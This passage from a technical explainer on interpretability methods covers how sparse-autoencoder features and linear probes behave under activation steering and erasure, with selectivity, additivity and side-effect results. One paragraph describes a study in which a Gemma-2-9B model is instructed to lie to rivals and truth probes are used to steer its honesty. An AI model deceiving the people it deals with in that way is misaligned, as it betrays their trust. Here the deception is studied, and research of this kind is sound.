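The high disentanglement is less impressive because the autoencoders have far more features than the data has labels, and Joshi and colleagues found that extra coordinates alone can raise the score. The result may also depend on the sentences being simple. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues tested published autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B on biographies labelled for gender and occupational income (high, medium or low). Disentanglement averaged only 0.58 across layers, although informativeness averaged 0.95.

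### Steering selectivity and independence

High disentanglement suggests that steering a concept's best feature should leave the other concepts alone. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the feature to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used probes on the model's final layer to estimate how the probability of every concept value had changed. Let $\hat f_i$ be the feature chosen for value $i$, such as "science", and let

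$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|\log p(z_j \mid \text{steering } \hat f_i) - \log p(z_j)\right|$$

be the effect of steering it on value $j$. Steering selectivity and steering independence are

$$S_i = \frac{\Delta_{ii}}{\sum_j \Delta_{ij}}, \qquad I_i = \frac{\Delta_{ii}}{\sum_j \Delta_{ji}}$$

The sums cover only values of other concepts, because making a sentence more scientific should make it less like news. Selectivity is high if a feature affects little besides its own concept, and independence is high if other features have little effect on that concept.

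In the example at the start of this section, steering $a$ changes the evidence for the concept by 2 and for the confound by 1. If we use evidence in place of log-probability, feature $a$ has a selectivity of 2. $b$ affects only the confound, so its selectivity is unlimited. Independence is unlimited for the concept, which only $a$ affects, and 2 for the confound.

The table gives the averages from the 2025 version of the paper for autoencoders trained on nearly uncorrelated and highly correlated data.

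| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

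Mean selectivity is close to 0.3 in all but one case. The denominator is a sum over the seven to nine values of the other concepts, so a feature that affected every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. At a selectivity of 0.3, the average side effect is 37% to 48% as large as the intended effect. Features therefore favour their own concepts, but with substantial side effects. The best features were much more selective, scoring 0.89 for the ReLU autoencoders on Pythia.

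Training the autoencoder on less correlated sentences barely reduced the side effects, so correlation in its training data can't be their main cause. This suggests that balanced data alone won't produce features that control one concept at a time.

### Effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues also tested what they call disjointness. Two features are disjoint if steering both has the same effect as the two separate effects added together:

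$$\Delta(\hat f_i, \hat f_j) = \Delta(\hat f_i) + \Delta(\hat f_j)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the signed change in the log-odds of a concept value. The sum predicted the combined effect with an $R^2$ that was usually 1.00 and never below 0.93.

Additive effects are compatible with large side effects. In the earlier example, adding 2 to $a$ raises the evidence for the confound by 1, adding 2 to $b$ raises it by 2, and doing both raises it by 3. If the later layers respond linearly, the effects of two features add up even when both point in the same direction. Additivity therefore doesn't establish that features act on separate subspaces, though Mueller and colleagues read it as a sign that they do. The test rules out only interactions, where one feature changes the effect of another.

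For the sparse shift autoencoders, additivity follows from the design. Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, which the probes also read. The model does no further processing between the intervention and a linear probe, so the changes in the probe's log-odds must add up. The other autoencoders work on a middle layer, where additivity is an empirical finding about the rest of the model.

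If the effects of features add up, a researcher can combine features to cancel a side effect. In the example, adding 2 to $a$ and subtracting 1 from $b$ changes the evidence for the concept but not for the confound. Low selectivity for single features therefore doesn't prove that the model's concepts are inseparable, especially when each concept is spread over ten or more features.

### How far to trust the side effects

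The steering scores depend on another set of probes, which could have confounds of their own. Mueller and colleagues checked that each final-layer probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others. But they checked this on ordinary activations, which doesn't show how the probes respond to activations that steering has pushed well outside the usual range. Using log-probabilities can also magnify small changes in probability. Raising an absent value from 0.001 to 0.01 counts for slightly more than raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the absent value remains very unlikely.

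Steering strength affects the model as well as the probes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a Gemma-2 feature that is active on the word "primary". Steering it at moderate strength had no meaningful effect on the text, but at high strength the model repeated "school" over and over. Repetition like this would change almost any measure of the output, whatever the feature represents.

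In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards each of about 50 behaviours, at strengths that didn't make the text degenerate. Another language model then rated the results for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. Side effects are therefore not just an artefact of probes or of steering too strongly.

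Side effects also depend on which behaviour is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A symmetric measure such as cosine can't capture this difference. The cosine between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative similarity measure explained only 23%. A low cosine between two probes is therefore poor evidence that a researcher can change one concept alone.

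But not every side effect is a failure of separation, because some concepts are related. In the data from Ong and colleagues, a single contrast between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation, and a response can hardly become more concise while explaining everything in greater depth. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering models along one of two cultural dimensions also moved them along the other, by 72% to 81% as much. The two dimensions are also correlated across countries in survey data, at 0.47, so a model might link them because people do. The generated sentences are a cleaner test because a past-tense sentence need not be negative or scientific.

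### Directions that detect and directions that control

The feature that best detects a concept may be the wrong one to steer. Arad and colleagues gave each autoencoder feature two scores. The input score is high if the tokens that activate the feature match the tokens that its direction promotes. The output score is high if steering the feature makes the model more likely to produce the promoted tokens. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were highest in early layers and output scores in late ones. Removing features with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold on a standard benchmark.

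Mueller and colleagues took this into account by choosing features with gradients, which estimate how much each feature affects the final-layer probe for the target concept. This method favours features with a large effect on the target but doesn't penalise effects on other concepts. In the version published in 2026, they chose features by their correlation with the label and used gradients as a check. The features chosen with gradients had much larger effects and slightly lower selectivity, so the side effects didn't depend on one way of choosing features.

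Probes have the same problem. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations of the two classes, and $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance. A small $\lambda$ gives a probe that corrects for correlated noise, and a very large one gives the plain difference between the averages. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of the activation change so that every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

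In three models, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference between average activations. But for truthfulness, steering along the best probe had 21% to 64% as much effect as steering along that difference. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective, though Sadeghi and Becker attribute much of this exception to their use of different texts for probing and steering.

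A compromise between accuracy and steering may be possible. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes restricted to directions that strongly affect later layers. These steered much better than ordinary probes, and their median accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes.

### What a failed intervention shows

A probe may detect its concept perfectly even if steering along its direction has no effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares steering along two truth probes in a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to lie to rivals. At layer 32, reversing the sign of the steering along the mixed-fitted probe changed the share of truthful answers by 12.5 percentage points on trials where the secret bit was 1. The ally-fitted probe, which was much less accurate on rival trials, changed it by 45.2 points. At layer 24, strong steering along either direction controlled the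 answer completely, and at layer 40 neither had much effect. A null result at one layer and strength is therefore weak evidence against the probe.

Erasure can fail without the researcher noticing. When Jayabahu removed the probe's direction, the model's behaviour didn't change, but a new probe could still read the secret bit with an AUROC of 1.000. Removing up to eight directions at layer 32 lowered the AUROC to about 0.6, still slightly above the level for shuffled labels. Because the information was still there, the unchanged behaviour isn't evidence that the model doesn't use it.

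Removing a direction may also have no effect because its probe is weak. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on how often models abandoned their answers. Removing one whose probe scored 0.778 reduced that rate by 4.8 percentage points. The probe that scored 0.632 was significantly better than chance, so statistical significance did not guarantee an effect. But three directions are too few to establish a threshold score.

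A null result is more informative when the same kind of intervention succeeds on something else. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) pairs every null result for empathy directions with such a positive control. Unchanged behaviour is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't use what the probe reads if the control works, a new probe confirms the erasure, and the researcher has tried several layers and intervention strengths. The probe could still detect the concept accurately.

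When erasing a direction changes a model's behaviour, the cause may be damage to something other than the target concept. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that erasing a direction associated with failures in a medical model lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Most of the signal along that direction was shared with the computation needed for the task.

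### What a successful intervention shows

A successful intervention shows that some part of the activation affects the model's behaviour. Researchers need other measurements to tell whether that part represents the concept. In Jayabahu's game, strong steering at layer 24 made every answer truthful when the secret bit was 1 and every answer false when it was 0, because the steering made the model favour one answer regardless of the truth. Someone who tested only trials where the bit was 1 would have thought that steering had made the model honest.

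Even a perfectly selective intervention doesn't validate the probe whose direction it uses. Suppose the activation is $(c+s,\ s)$, and the model recovers the concept by subtracting the second coordinate from the first and reads the confound from the second. Consider two probes:

| Probe weights | What the probe reads | Effect of steering on the concept | Effect on the confound |
|---|---|---|---|
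| (1, −1) | $c$ | +2 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | $c+s$ | +1 | 0 |

The clean probe fails the selectivity test and the confounded one passes it. A probe's score depends on how its weights combine the activation's coordinates, while the effect of steering with the same vector depends on how the model's later layers combine those coordinates.

A researcher can test the probe itself by changing the confound and checking the probe's score. Adding (1, 1) to this activation changes the confound but not the concept. The clean probe's score stays the same, while the confounded probe's score rises by 1.

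The test requires an intervention that changes only the confound. One candidate is to intervene on a subspace that satisfies both of RAVEL's requirements for the confound, provided the concept is among the attributes that must stay the same. Another is to rewrite the text so that only the confound differs, which avoids activations that the model would never produce.
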